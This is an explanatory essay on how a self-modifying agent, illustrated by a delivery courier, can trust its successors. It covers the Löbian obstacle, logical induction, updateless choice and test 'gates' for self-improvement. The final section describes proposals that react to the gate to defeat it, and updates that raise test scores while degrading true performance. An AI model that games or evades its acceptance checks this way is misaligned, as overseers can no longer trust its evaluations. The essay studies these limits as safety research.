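Suppose that the courier reasons in T and that its proposed successor does too, under the same rule. Let *g* be "the medicine stays sealed". The courier can show that the successor will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* leads to *g*. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that *b* really does lead to *g*, for actions that it hasn't thought of yet:

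□(*b* → *g*) → (*b* → *g*)

An agent might build a successor that uses the same proof system and takes only actions it can prove to be safe. By Löb's theorem, the original agent can prove that the successor's proof guarantees an action's safety only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, so there would be little point in having a more capable successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

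The courier's standard doesn't settle whether the successor is acceptable. Because the courier may act only on proof, it can't approve the successor, even though it has found nothing wrong with it. It can't approve its own future reasoning on this basis either.

The courier could approve a successor that used a weaker theory if T proves that everything in the weaker theory is true. But Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that in a series of such agents, each must have a weaker theory than the agent that built it, and so can prove less.

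Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. As another partial solution, Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. A courier could then leave finding proofs to a new robot but keep control of the wheels. For an agent that rewrites itself, this might mean protecting some of its code from change.

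The obstacle arises in this form only when an agent demands proof that its successor's conclusions are true in general, instead of accepting good evidence. Hibbard points out that, as of 2014, AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic.

### Does the obstacle apply to BDI agents?

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to most BDI programs. The ordinary courier takes the river road because one of its stored plans fits the situation, without first proving that the plan will work. The theorem therefore doesn't stop it from adopting a new reconsideration policy.

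The logics that describe BDI agents come closer to the problem. Rao and Georgeff use a standard logic of belief known as KD45. It includes necessitation, distribution and introspection, with □ now meaning "the agent believes", so self-reference is the only condition missing from Löb's proof. It also requires that the agent never believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that adding self-referential sentences then leads to disaster:

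1. The agent doesn't believe any contradiction. It is therefore trivially true that if the agent believes a given contradiction, that contradiction is true.
2. By necessitation, the agent believes the statement in line 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes the contradiction.

Rao and Georgeff's agent avoids the problem posed by Löb's sentence because its language can't express a sentence that refers to itself. This limit is also part of why the agent can't state its own commitment strategy as a single belief. A designer who gave the agent a richer language, so that it could reason about its standards in general, would have to either keep Löb's sentence out of that language or give up one of the other conditions.

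Ahrenbach's main proposal gives up introspection, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. The agent believes only what, as far as it can tell, it could know. It is modest in that it doesn't assume all its beliefs amount to knowledge. Giving up introspection is a drawback for a courier that is supposed to examine its own reasoning, because it may be unaware of some of the beliefs it needs to examine.

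The proposal has a more serious problem. It keeps the principle that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Together, these lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "The courier doesn't know this sentence." If the courier knew it, it would be true, so the courier wouldn't know it. This proves that the courier doesn't know the sentence, which is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is a theorem. By the rule, the courier therefore knows it. Removing introspection protects the logic from Löb's theorem, but it can't prevent this self-referential contradiction, which doesn't depend on introspection.

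### Logical induction

Probability offers another way around the obstacle. Ordinary probability theory isn't suited to this because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a logical inductor, a reasoner that can be unsure about logic and mathematics and improves as it thinks.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Traders look for patterns that the prices don't reflect. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits over time. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion.

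A logical inductor reasoning about Peano arithmetic learns to trust the theory for every practical purpose without settling whether it is consistent. The inductor gradually becomes confident that no proof shorter than some limit leads to a contradiction, even if the limit grows extremely fast from day to day. But its probability that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction never approaches 0 or 1.

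It also learns to trust its own future beliefs. If Pₙ(φ) is its probability for φ on day *n*, and *m* is a later day, the result is roughly:

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

For example, suppose the courier wonders whether a complicated schedule will fit into the day. If it assumes that after more calculation it will give a probability above 80% that the schedule fits, it should already give a probability of at least about 80% on that assumption. An agent that needs proof cannot have this kind of trust in itself, by Löb's theorem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, explains that this trust is possible only if the reasoner has limited precision about its future probabilities, because self-referential sentences would otherwise cause problems again.

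Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes computing power and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. They also note that it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

A logical inductor could at most supply a BDI agent's beliefs. It has no desires or intentions, so the result gives the courier no reason to trust the desires or intentions it will have tomorrow. The result also concerns a reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. If the courier were considering a different way of forming beliefs, it would again have to compare methods, as in Lewis's problem.

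### Trusting one's later choices

Demski and colleagues extend this kind of trust from beliefs to choices. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. Their main theorem is about an updateless agent that makes one decision at a time, without knowing exactly what it will decide later. Under certain assumptions, the agent rates no action that modifies itself above the best action that doesn't.

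The courier can illustrate the argument. Suppose that before leaving the depot, it could fix in advance which gate it will use at the clinic:

1. Fixing the gate is worth no more than leaving the choice open and then choosing that gate anyway. This is a fairness assumption, which rules out a world that rewards or punishes the courier for how it reaches its decisions.
2. Choosing that gate is worth no more than the best combination of a departure time and a gate.
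3. The courier expects its later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be part of the best combination.
4. It therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice open.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it does better to press red, so it may end up with $5. Such an agent would gain by forcing itself to press green. The theorem excludes these cases by assumption.

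The agent must also correctly estimate the value of its later choice before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present their theorems as sketches, and think a realistic version would need something like logical induction to handle limits on computation. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, argues that the agent can start with mistaken estimates as long as it learns. If its errors shrink to zero on average, so does the average advantage it sees in modifying itself. This version still requires either that the agent's choices in different situations be suitably independent or that the agent keep exploring.

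The theorem fits a BDI agent awkwardly. An ideal updateless agent doesn't need commitments, since it already does what it would have committed to. Bratman's planners make commitments largely because thinking is slow, and the theorem ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Even if the courier trusts its later judgement completely, it may have a good reason to choose the gate in advance, because doing so leaves it less to work out on arrival.

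### Tests in place of proofs

A designer would probably let the courier change its standards whenever a new version passes some test. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study how good such a test can be. They call the test a gate, which is a program that compares the current agent with a proposed replacement and always returns a decision. An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

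They prove that no gate can do this for all programs. Suppose the current courier fails at some task. Someone can then write a replacement that runs the gate on itself, fails at the task if the gate accepts it, and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate's decision is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. It also doesn't help to require only that the gate find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one.

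The theorem rules out a gate that is perfectly safe and also accepts every improvement. Safety alone is possible, since a gate that rejected everything would never make the courier worse. The theorem also depends on proposals being able to react to the gate. The courier's two candidate thresholds, eight minutes and ten, can't react to it, but code from a language model that has information about how the test works might.

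The guarantees hold again if the gate considers a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time. It can then find any improvement in the score measured within that time. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which every step raises this limited score and lowers the true one. For example, suppose the test is 100 deliveries, and each update makes the courier faster by skipping another maintenance check. If the missing checks cause breakdowns only after 1,000 deliveries, the courier could pass every test while getting steadily worse.

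Repeated testing also has a statistical problem. Suppose the courier judges policies by whether they correctly predict the faster road on all ten test days, and it has 1,024 policies that do no better than a coin toss. On average, one of them will be right on all ten days. A courier that can keep inventing policies will eventually find one that passes by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concludes more generally that a test on held-back data certifies an improvement only if the range of models the agent can reach by changing itself stays limited.

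Even an accurate test score can be a poor guide to which changes to keep. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) studies coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions that do best on programming tests. The versions with the best scores did not always have the most potential for further improvement, so the paper proposes judging a version partly by how well its descendants do. The courier's policies could differ in the same way. A policy of never leaving the river road might give the best results this week, but the courier would collect no journey times for the hill road that a later version could learn from.
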